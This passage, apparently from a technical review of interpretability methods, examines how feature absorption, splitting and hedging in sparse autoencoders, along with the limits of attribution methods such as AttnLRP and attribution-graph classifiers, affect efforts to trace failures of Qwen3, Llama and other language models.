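The same process occurs in small artificial datasets. An SAE with four latents recovered four features perfectly when the features occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. Under more realistic conditions, the child could weaken the parent latent without turning it off, so an inactive latent is the extreme case of a more general weakening. If the parent's strength varied, its latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and dropped to zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. If the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent had a value of 0.67 when both were present.

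Reconstruction error does not reveal this, because it is zero with or without absorption. In the grammar circuit and the scrambled request, part of the cause was in the error nodes, but here the labelled latents can contain all of it, with some under the wrong label.

Splitting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose there are only ten S-words, each making up 1% of tokens and each with its own latent. Keeping a general latent for S as well would mean an average of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 active latents per token. If the word latents also encode the first letter, the general latent is unnecessary and the average is 0.10. A wider dictionary has room for more word latents, which would explain why the absorption rate rises with width.

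### No common latent for "during"

Splitting also affects the output side of a model. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that each latent may represent something meaningful, such as a kind of context that calls for the word "during". In that case, the dictionary describes the text correctly, but its categories are too fine to explain why the model said "during". A smaller transcoder might have more general latents, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

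Despite this result, Haiku may still have a general representation of "during". The model raised the logit of the same token on all twelve prompts, so its final activations must have shared a component along that token's unembedding direction. Each narrow latent can include some of that direction, just as the latent for "short" includes some of the S direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for punctuation. If a dictionary has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, all three include the punctuation direction.

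### How this affects the search for a failure

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on twelve prompts, and on each of them a single feature adds 6 to the logit difference in favour of the wrong answer. The dictionary has split this feature into six latents, each active on a different two of the prompts. On any one prompt, one latent has an effect of 6, but averaged over all twelve prompts, each latent has an effect of only 1. Methods such as the one for the grammar circuit keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 2 would exclude all six latents, and the circuit would contain no cause for the failure.

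Each prompt has one decisive latent, but it varies from prompt to prompt, so the averages alone could make the cause look distributed. Looking at the effects on individual prompts before averaging would distinguish this from a distributed cause, and so would removing all six latents together.

Absorption is more likely to point a researcher to the wrong latent. A model might mishandle every word starting with S because of its feature for the letter. Setting the latent for S to zero would correct the model on most of these words but not on "short", because the latent for that word carries the letter feature instead. The researcher might wrongly conclude that "short" fails for a separate reason, and an attribution graph for that prompt would seem to confirm this by tracing the error to the latent for "short".

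Chanin and colleagues are especially concerned that latents meant to detect bias or deceptive behaviour could miss cases for no apparent reason. Absorption may also be part of why probes for harmful intent did poorly when they used only a few latents, although nobody has shown this.

The spelling task makes the gaps easy to find because everyone knows which words start with S. For a failure that nobody understands yet, there may be no labelled examples to train a probe on. Chanin and colleagues suggest instead looking for a difference between a latent's encoder direction and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Under absorption, the parent's encoder direction has a negative component along the child, but the direction it adds to the reconstruction does not. They caution that other things could also cause this difference.

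### Whether there is a correct dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that no dictionary size avoids both gaps and omissions, which would make these problems more serious. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and made up of indivisible parts.

One test of whether an SAE is complete adds a latent to it from a larger SAE. If reconstruction improves, the latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination would take too long, so researchers sorted the latents by similarity. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in an SAE with 768 latents.

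One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's average squared error was 3.29 on tokens where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE. Some of the smaller SAE's error therefore comes from features it lacks altogether.

Other latents in the larger SAE combined several latents from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, with two active for each object. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", so only one is active per object. Training for sparsity therefore favours the combined latents, even though colour and shape are independent.

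The researchers then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to break the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary into parts. It used about four parts per latent and accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The last part is what one would expect if the latent had absorbed a spelling feature. In a test of the parts' descriptions, GPT-4o-mini chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the parts leave the rest of the variance unexplained, they are no more canonical than the latents.

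Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They acknowledge that their methods don't show which width that is. They also studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. The choice is even harder when someone is looking for an unknown cause, because they don't know how general the relevant feature is.

Two dictionaries of the same size can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

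By this standard, two SAEs for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, the figure was 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's latents still had no match in the other eight.

Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but some of the unmatched ones had clear meanings. One seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A researcher who attributed a failure to such a latent might find nothing like it after retraining the SAE.

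The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionaries got wider or had more active latents. SAEs with a penalty on the latents' values overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs with such a penalty had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

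Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason for the differences between seeds. Absorption becomes rarer when more latents are active, but the overlap between seeds fell as the number of active latents rose. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed for SAEs trained on the residual stream and their SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs.

A later study makes the disagreement look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, but groups of them reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. For instance,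 two SAEs can have latents that span the same plane but point in different directions within it.

For a failure, this suggests changing the model's activations in the whole subspace instead of setting one unstable latent to zero. Ignoring unstable latents on the grounds that their average effect is small would also be risky. A latent for a rare word could have little effect across ordinary text and still determine the answer on that word, as latent 1085 does for "short".

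### Grouping latents by hand

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related latents into a "supernode". In one example, a model must complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different forms and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three latents promote the same later latents, so the researchers treat them as one node.

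They tested such groups by reversing the sign of every latent in a group. When they did this to the latents for a word in the name, the latents for its initial became weaker, as expected from the graph. This supports the grouping and is another case in which word latents supply the first letter.

How the researchers group latents depends on the claim they want to test. They may combine latents that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections. They tried to automate this by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Manual grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is the same across prompts, because each prompt may activate different members of a group.

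The groups may also reflect what the researchers expect to find. They know the model's output when they group the latents, and with hundreds to choose from, they could put together a plausible explanation that holds for only one prompt. Fixing the groups in advance and testing them on new prompts would guard against this.

### Nested dictionaries and their costs

A Matryoshka SAE tries to prevent the gaps during training. It contains several dictionaries, each nested inside the next, and its loss adds up their errors:

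loss = Σ ‖x − SAE_m(x)‖²

Here SAE_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and the sum runs over a few values of m. Some designs add a sparsity penalty for each dictionary.

Suppose the latent for S is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in a larger one. If the S latent is active on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only the "short" feature, and the squared error is 1. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary misses both features, and the squared error is 2. Because "short" makes up 1% of tokens, this gap raises the average squared error by 0.01, which counteracts the benefit of using fewer latents.

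Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It contains smaller dictionaries of 2,048 to 30,720 latents. They compared the Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents.

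| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train, but it was better at removing one concept without affecting others. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the researchers increased its size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. Its reconstruction error was higher, yet the dictionary with the lower error had almost ten times as much absorption, so reconstruction is again a poor guide here.

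However, the small inner dictionaries can mix correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when a dictionary has too few latents. In one example, a single latent has to represent a parent feature, which occurs alone on 30% of tokens, and a child feature, which occurs with the parent on another 10%. A latent for the parent alone would reconstruct the first group perfectly and have a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10 over all tokens. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the child gives errors of about 0.08 and 0.45, which lowers the average to 0.07.

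Squared error rewards a slightly wrong latent, an effect the researchers call hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss and gets worse in narrow dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from sparsity and gets worse in wide ones. Any correlation between two features can be enough to cause hedging, even if neither implies the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the training should remove that part and shift the old latent's direction. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected by chance. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

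The smallest dictionary inside the Gemma SAE had only 2,048 latents, so its general latents may contain parts of other features. If a researcher tests the cause of a failure by setting such a latent to zero, and the model's answer becomes correct, the latent's label may not describe the part whose removal corrected the answer.

Chanin and colleagues found that they could balance absorption against hedging by adjusting each nested dictionary's weight in the loss, but neither problem disappeared. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which continues work on the design, still lists splitting, absorption and the merging of features that often occur together among the limitations of current SAEs.

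## Benchmark mistakes of Qwen3 that attribution did not explain

In the cases so far, researchers used dictionaries to look for causes, and most of the models behaved correctly. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied real failures without a dictionary. They collected wrong answers that Qwen3 models gave on standard benchmarks and tried to trace each one to words in the prompt or to activations inside the model. This worked for many failures to follow instructions but for few mathematical mistakes.

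### Reducing a wrong answer to two tokens

A benchmark marks a whole answer as wrong, but attribution needs a single number to divide up. Tan and colleagues therefore look for the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong. Four language models each propose a token, and people check the proposals on which at least two models agree. On the three benchmarks with published agreement figures, at least two models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in about 87% to 89%.

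The researchers then replace the wrong token with the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely tokens at that point that lets the answer continue correctly. If none does, they try the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and as a last resort they choose a token themselves. They try to explain the logit difference between the wrong token and its replacement. They keep only pairs with a difference above 1, which means the model assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of its replacement.

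This approach is called contrastive attribution because it aims to explain why the model preferred one token to a particular alternative.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network to divide the logit difference among the input tokens. Its inventors designed it to measure how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's predictions, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted it to transformers.

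The calculation first assigns the whole logit difference to the last hidden state (the residual stream after the last layer) as its "relevance". At a linear layer, each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. Suppose a unit has relevance 8 and value 4, with one input contributing 6 and the other −2. The inputs then receive 8 × 6/4 = 12 and 8 × (−2/4) = −4, which still add up to 8. Where a nonlinear function acts on a single unit, the relevance passes through unchanged, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

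Attention is as hard to handle here as in attribution graphs, because there is no obvious way to divide a product's relevance among its factors. Tan and colleagues use a version called AttnLRP, which gives half of the relevance to each factor and replaces the softmax with a linear approximation. Its rules conserve relevance only approximately.

Each input token ends up with a score, which is positive if the token supported the wrong output and negative if it supported the replacement. The researchers display these scores as a heatmap over the prompt. They also build a graph in which each node is the entire hidden state of one token at one layer, and each edge is the relevance passed between two hidden states. To save time, they calculate many edges in one backward pass.

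This method uses no SAE or transcoder, so it has no reconstruction error and no error nodes. If a failure remains unexplained, a poor dictionary isn't the reason. But the nodes have no labels, so the graph shows how much relevance passed through a hidden state but not what that state represented.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores also depend on the rules for dividing relevance between multiplied numbers. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two inputs. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24.

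You and colleagues also compared LRP scores with the effect of masking each token in BERT, an older language model. On one text-classification benchmark, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with these effects. CP-LRP, a simpler version that holds attention patterns fixed, reached 0.52. On a benchmark with longer texts, the two were about equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Masking is an imperfect standard because it produces unusual inputs, and the results may not carry over to Qwen3.

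### Which failures qualified

Tan and colleagues could use only about a fifth of the failures they collected. The GAIA2 failures came from Qwen3-4B. The others came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the benchmark tests | Following instructions | Multi-step tasks with tools | Mathematics | Writing code |
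| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Average input length in tokens | 54 | 12,374 | 116 | 169 |
| Excluded: output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Excluded: no first wrong token found | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Excluded: no replacement found | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Excluded: logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Usable | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |

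The exclusions and the usable share should add up to 100%, but they come to about 107% for IFEval and 105% for MATH, so the figures for individual stages are approximate.

The most common reason for exclusion was that no single replacement token led to a correct answer. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will go wrong again after any correction, and a mistake that builds up over several steps may have no single turning point. Requiring the wrong token to have a clear lead also excludes cases where another token was almost as likely. The remaining failures, which one token could have prevented, should be the easiest to locate, so the success rate among them is weak evidence about the other four-fifths.

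To check whether their choice of replacement mattered, the researchers tried three more replacements for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong output stayed the same. This suggests that the heatmaps are fairly stable for failures that already have a good replacement, but the check didn't cover failures that lack one.

The number of usable failures is unclear. The percentages in the table imply about 55 for IFEval, 37 for MATH and 53 for EvalPlus, or 145 in total, but an appendix describes "all 57 clean failure traces" from these benchmarks, with 21, 17 and 19 respectively. The EvalPlus numbers may be consistent, because two annotators labelled 19 cases before agreeing on common standards and 34 afterwards, which makes 53. If so, the 57 may be only a first batch. Nothing similar accounts for the missing IFEval and MATH cases. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*,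 the code that accompanies the study, contains no traces or prompts that would let outsiders recount the failures.

### What the heatmaps and graphs revealed

The annotators sorted each failure into one of three groups, depending on whether they could see a reason for it in the heatmap, only in the graph, or in neither. They then assigned a pattern of failure to each case in which they had found a reason. Comparing the number of cases at these two stages gives approximate shares:

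| | IFEval | EvalPlus | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures sorted | 21 | 34 | 16 |
| Reason visible in heatmap or graph | 18 (86%) | 24 (71%) | 5 (31%) |
| Reason visible in neither | 3 (14%) | 10 (29%) | 11 (69%) |

On GAIA2, as on IFEval and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues found that the heatmap was enough in most cases.

The IFEval and MATH counts date from before the annotators agreed on common standards, so the final shares may differ, especially for MATH. At that stage, the annotators gave the same verdict on 71% of IFEval failures but only half of the MATH failures. They agreed on 88% of the 34 EvalPlus cases, which they labelled later.

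The heatmap revealed a reason for the failure in 34 of the 57 traces in the appendix. In the first round, the annotators counted 35 of 56 failures as explained by the heatmaps and graphs together. If these are largely the same cases, the graphs explained very few failures that the heatmaps did not.

In one such failure, the prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat the request word for word and then give two names for a tonic in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets, with a logit difference of 5.25. In the heatmap, the brackets and "First" had large scores on opposite sides. In the graph, support for the brackets moved ahead at layer 16, but "First" gained more over the remaining layers.

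This describes the preference in detail, but the prompt suggests a simpler explanation. In the prompt, the sentence "First repeat the request above…" comes right after the passage that the model had just copied, so the model may have simply continued copying. Someone could test this by changing the first word of that sentence and checking whether the model writes the new word instead.

### The instruction about commas

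For one IFEval prompt, Qwen3-0.6B had to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. The prompt included the instruction "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." The model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The replacement token was " and".

The word "commas" should have had a negative score in the heatmap for Qwen3-0.6B, as a reason against writing a comma, but it did not. For Qwen3-4B, its score was clearly negative. Tan and colleagues classify the smaller model's failure as underweighting a relevant token, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Other failures involved overweighting an irrelevant token, and some showed both patterns.

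However, the paper's comparison of methods reports that AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in this prompt. If that importance was positive, the model didn't ignore the instruction. Mentioning commas may have made a comma more likely, in which case the instruction had the opposite of its intended effect.

Deleting the sentence about commas would distinguish these possibilities. If the sentence had no effect, the logit difference in favour of the comma should stay about the same. If it discouraged the comma too weakly, the difference should rise, and if it encouraged the comma, the difference should fall. A heatmap without a strong negative score would be read as underweighting in all three cases, but a developer would need to correct each one differently.

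### The digit after 1.4

In a MATH problem, Qwen3-0.6B had written (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4 and had to choose the next digit. The correct digit was "1" (the value is about 1.4148), but neither the heatmap nor the graph showed why the model preferred "0".

The correct digit isn't in the prompt, and the model has to compute it from numbers that all matter, so there is no neglected word to find. Knowing how strongly "1.0175" or "20" supported each digit would not show what the model did with those numbers.

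Several different processes could have produced the mistake. Expanding the power gives

(1 + 0.0175)²⁰ = 1 + 0.35 + 0.0582 + 0.0061 + …

The first three terms add up to about 1.408, and the fourth brings the total to 1.414. A model would write "0" if it approximated the power but left out the fourth term, if it settled on 1.4 and added a zero, or if it recalled a similar calculation. The graph does not distinguish between these possibilities because its nodes don't show what the hidden states represent.

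### Whether finer analysis would explain the rest

Tan and colleagues attribute the poor result on MATH to the coarseness of their graphs and say that numerical errors often require neuron-level analysis. They did not do this analysis systematically, so the claim is still a conjecture.

The graphs probably hide some contributions, because a node's relevance is the sum over all the entries of its hidden state, and opposing contributions cancel out. If one entry contributes 7 and another −7, the node's relevance is zero, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the pruning step removes it. A finer graph would keep both entries.

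Separating the graph's entries would not show what they represent. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a researcher might get a much larger graph that is no easier to read. The work on arithmetic that Tan and colleagues cite used transcoder latents instead of neurons, but latents would bring back reconstruction error. If the model computes digits from many small contributions, a finer graph would list them without singling out a cause. The finer graph would also still depend on the same rules for dividing products.

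In another MATH failure, the graph traced the preference for the wrong token mostly to the first token of the input, with little from the reasoning in the prompt. Language models often attend heavily to this position, and the researchers exclude special tokens when scaling their heatmaps because those tokens' scores are so large. They conclude that an internal bias caused the mistake.

The first token's hidden state cannot depend on the problem, because a token cannot attend to later ones. It is the same for every input that begins with that token, whether the model answers correctly or not. The amount of attention it receives from later tokens can vary, but the graph does not explain that variation. A trace that ends there, like one that ends at an error node, can't show why the model got this particular prompt wrong.

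The case for finer analysis would be stronger if someone found the entries responsible for the "0" in (1.0175)²⁰ and changing them produced a "1". The same entries should then matter for other powers the model gets wrong.

### No clear types of graph

Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure in the 23 traces whose heatmaps showed no reason for the mistake. For each trace, they recorded how relevance at the final token grew from layer to layer, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the curves into three groups. Relevance grew steadily in 13 traces, rose quickly and then more gently in 7, and levelled off early before surging in 3.

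These groups did not match where the relevance came from. Tan and colleagues divided the relevance into contributions from the opening token, contributions from other tokens, and a remainder they call self-bias. When they grouped the traces by these sources instead, the adjusted Rand index with the original groups was −0.004. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and about 0 means they agree only by chance. They therefore warn against treating the original groups as distinct types of failure.

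The name "self-bias" may also be misleading. The term covers everything that, in the layer being examined, doesn't come from another token, including information that earlier layers had already moved to the final position. A high self-bias therefore does not show that the model ignored the prompt.

Two patterns held across the traces. Other tokens contributed most in the middle layers, and the largest changes in the sources of relevance usually came in the last six to eight of the 28 layers. Tan and colleagues recommend targeting those late layers when trying to correct the model. But they measured changes in absolute size, and average relevance at the final token rose from 0.66 to 18.85 over the network, so changes would tend to look largest near the end even if the decisive step came earlier.

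### Whether "underweighting" explains a failure

Saying that Qwen3 underweights an instruction may only restate that the model didn't follow it. AttnLRP calculates these weights from the logit difference, so a low score for the instruction is not an independent observation of what the model did. The description becomes an explanation if it correctly predicts what would have changed the answer.

The most direct evidence comes from a masking experiment on 60 failures from all four benchmarks. Tan and colleagues masked the input tokens in order of score until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

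| | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The high-scoring tokens clearly affect the output, and both versions of LRP find them more efficiently than simple gradients do. But the researchers call a failure fixed as soon as a different token becomes the top prediction, even if that token is also wrong. They report no comparison with masking random tokens, so we don't know how easily these predictions would have changed anyway.

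The experiment also tests the wrong claim. Masking removes tokens that pushed the model towards its mistake, so it can support the claim that the model overweighted them. Testing whether the model underweighted an instruction would require increasing that instruction's influence, for example by raising the model's attention to it. If the comma then disappeared, and the same change made the model follow other instructions it had ignored, underweighting would be a real explanation.

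Some of Qwen3's apparent overweighting of irrelevant tokens may come from the attribution method, AttnLRP. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven popular methods of scoring input tokens and found that they give weight to irrelevant text, especially in long inputs. If AttnLRP does the same, it could exaggerate how often Qwen3 makes this error on GAIA2, whose inputs average more than 12,000 tokens.

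Tan and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B the IFEval prompts that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, together with its output up to the mistake. The larger models usually preferred the correct token. The instruction's average score was zero or above in the smallest model and clearly negative in the larger ones. Where the larger models still made the mistake, the scores were nearly the same at every size. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve for the right reasons.

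Much of this pattern arises because the scores approximately add up to the logit difference. When that difference becomes negative, some of the scores must too. The scores for the description of the task and for the answer so far also fell, so the improvement wasn't specific to the instruction. Choosing prompts that the smallest model had failed also exaggerates the improvement, because even another model of the same size would probably get some of them right.

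The same problems affect their study of Olmo 3, an open language model with published checkpoints from different stages of training. They collected IFEval failures from a checkpoint after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and followed them through twelve later checkpoints. The average logit difference fell steadily. The largest changes in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Training on pairs of better and worse responses lowered the scores further, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, had a smaller effect.

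The two large drops came mainly from the task description and the answer so far, while the instruction's score declined more gradually. If underweighted instructions had been the main cause of these failures, we would expect the instruction's score to change most when the model improved fastest. These results fit better with the model gradually relying less on familiar continuations of its own text.

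Editing the prompt can test such explanations without relying on the scores. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested which edits changed it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

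## Reasoning errors predicted from the shape of the attribution graph

Tan and colleagues looked for the cause of each failure in its attribution graph. An easier task is to predict from the graph whether the model has made a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They summarised each step's attribution graph as a list of numbers and trained a classifier to tell wrong steps from correct ones. The classifier worked well on arithmetic, but they traced the mistake to a particular latent in only two cases.

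### From a reasoning step to a list of numbers

The researchers studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a transcoder for each of its 32 MLP layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 latents and keeps the 128 most active ones for each token. The researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoders and built one attribution graph per reasoning step, using the library that Hanna and colleagues describe. They then pruned each graph, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

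The classifier receives three kinds of statistics. Global statistics include the number of nodes and the model's confidence about the next token. Node statistics describe how active the latents are, which layers they belong to and how much they influence the output, along with the total and average influence of the error nodes. Topological statistics describe the connections, and include the graph's density (the share of possible edges that exist) and the length of the shortest path from a prompt token to the output. They also include centrality, which is high for nodes that have many edges or lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes.

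The classifier itself uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Each graph starts from the model's predictions at the last token of the step. By then, the model has already written the mistake, so the graph traces what it will write next, not how it made the mistake. When the researchers used the last token of the previous step instead, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean logic, but hardly changed on word problems. These earlier graphs can't contain traces of a mistake the model hasn't made yet, but they only cover the prediction of the new step's first token, which is often not where the mistake is.

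### Scores on three tasks

Two of the tasks used generated expressions with 3 to 10 operators, either Boolean ("True or False") or arithmetic with single-digit numbers. The third was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the generated expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be a valid calculation that uses a wrong number.

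| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of best method using output probabilities or logits | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of best method using hidden states | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The graph classifier beat all ten competing methods on every task, but most of those methods need no training, while the classifier learned from thousands of labelled steps. The fairest comparison is with two probes the researchers trained on the hidden states. Those probes did little better than guessing. The Boolean result is also less certain than one would expect from the number of steps, because only about 250 of them are wrong. With a fifth of the data set aside for testing, the score depends on about 50 wrong steps.

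Even the arithmetic classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 steps, about 120 are wrong, and it would catch 114 of those but also flag almost 3,700 correct steps. The researchers present the method as a scientific tool because building a graph for every step takes far too much computation for routine checking.

### Which properties carried the signal

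On arithmetic, the researchers removed each group of statistics in turn and retrained the classifier. Removing the node statistics lowered the AUROC most, from 0.925 to 0.883. It fell to 0.896 without the global statistics and to 0.909 without the topological ones. So the graph's shape, in the narrow sense of how its nodes are connected, added the least. The groups overlap, so each may contain more information than these small drops suggest.

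Error-node influence was one of the node statistics, but the study does not report how much it contributed. Zhao and colleagues also made a conference poster showing five properties that differ between correct and wrong steps on GSM8K, and error-node influence is not among them. The five are the total number of active latents, the number left after pruning, average node influence, graph density and average edge weight. Their averages differ by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations.

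The total number of active latents differs the most, but it may mainly measure text length. With 128 latents at each of 32 layers, a token has up to 4,096 active latents, so a text of 250 tokens has about a million. The totals on the poster range from roughly half a million to two million, or about 120 to 490 tokens. Longer problems tend to be harder, so length could predict mistakes without explaining how they happen. Llama solved 95% of the arithmetic problems with three operators, but only 53% of those with ten.

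Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, and the classifier still outperformed the competing methods. This controls for the size of the problem but not for how far into the solution a step comes. None of the competing methods uses length alone, so we don't know how well length alone would do.

A simple rule based on length can be hard to beat in similar tasks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares probes with such a rule. In one comparison on held-out problems, the rule scored 0.48 and the probe scored between 0.34 and 0.36, with the rule scoring higher in all ten runs. In another, an average of five probes did slightly better than the rule.

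### Why the classifier does not explain the mistakes

If the classifier had found a general sign of faulty reasoning, it should also work on tasks it was not trained on. It mostly didn't, as the AUROC scores show:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
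| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

A score below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mistakes on different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. The classifier may also have learned properties of each task that have little to do with reasoning, such as the length of its difficult problems. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but it had seen examples of every task it was tested on.

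When the researchers plotted the graphs' numbers in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the larger region covered by the correct ones. Some correct steps lay far from any mistake, but most mistakes had correct steps nearby. A graph in the shared region looks like those of many correct steps, so its shape alone can't show that the step is wrong.

Tan and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer growth of relevance did not sort Qwen3's failures into clear types. The classifier could still succeed because it only had to separate wrong steps from correct ones, not sort the wrong ones into types or find their cause. If wrong steps had denser graphs on average, for example, a classifier could use density to predict mistakes on new arithmetic problems, but nobody would know which edges to remove to correct a particular mistake, or whether removing any of them would help.

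### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues changed individual latents to test whether the classifier could lead to a cause. They report two cases, both from the arithmetic task.

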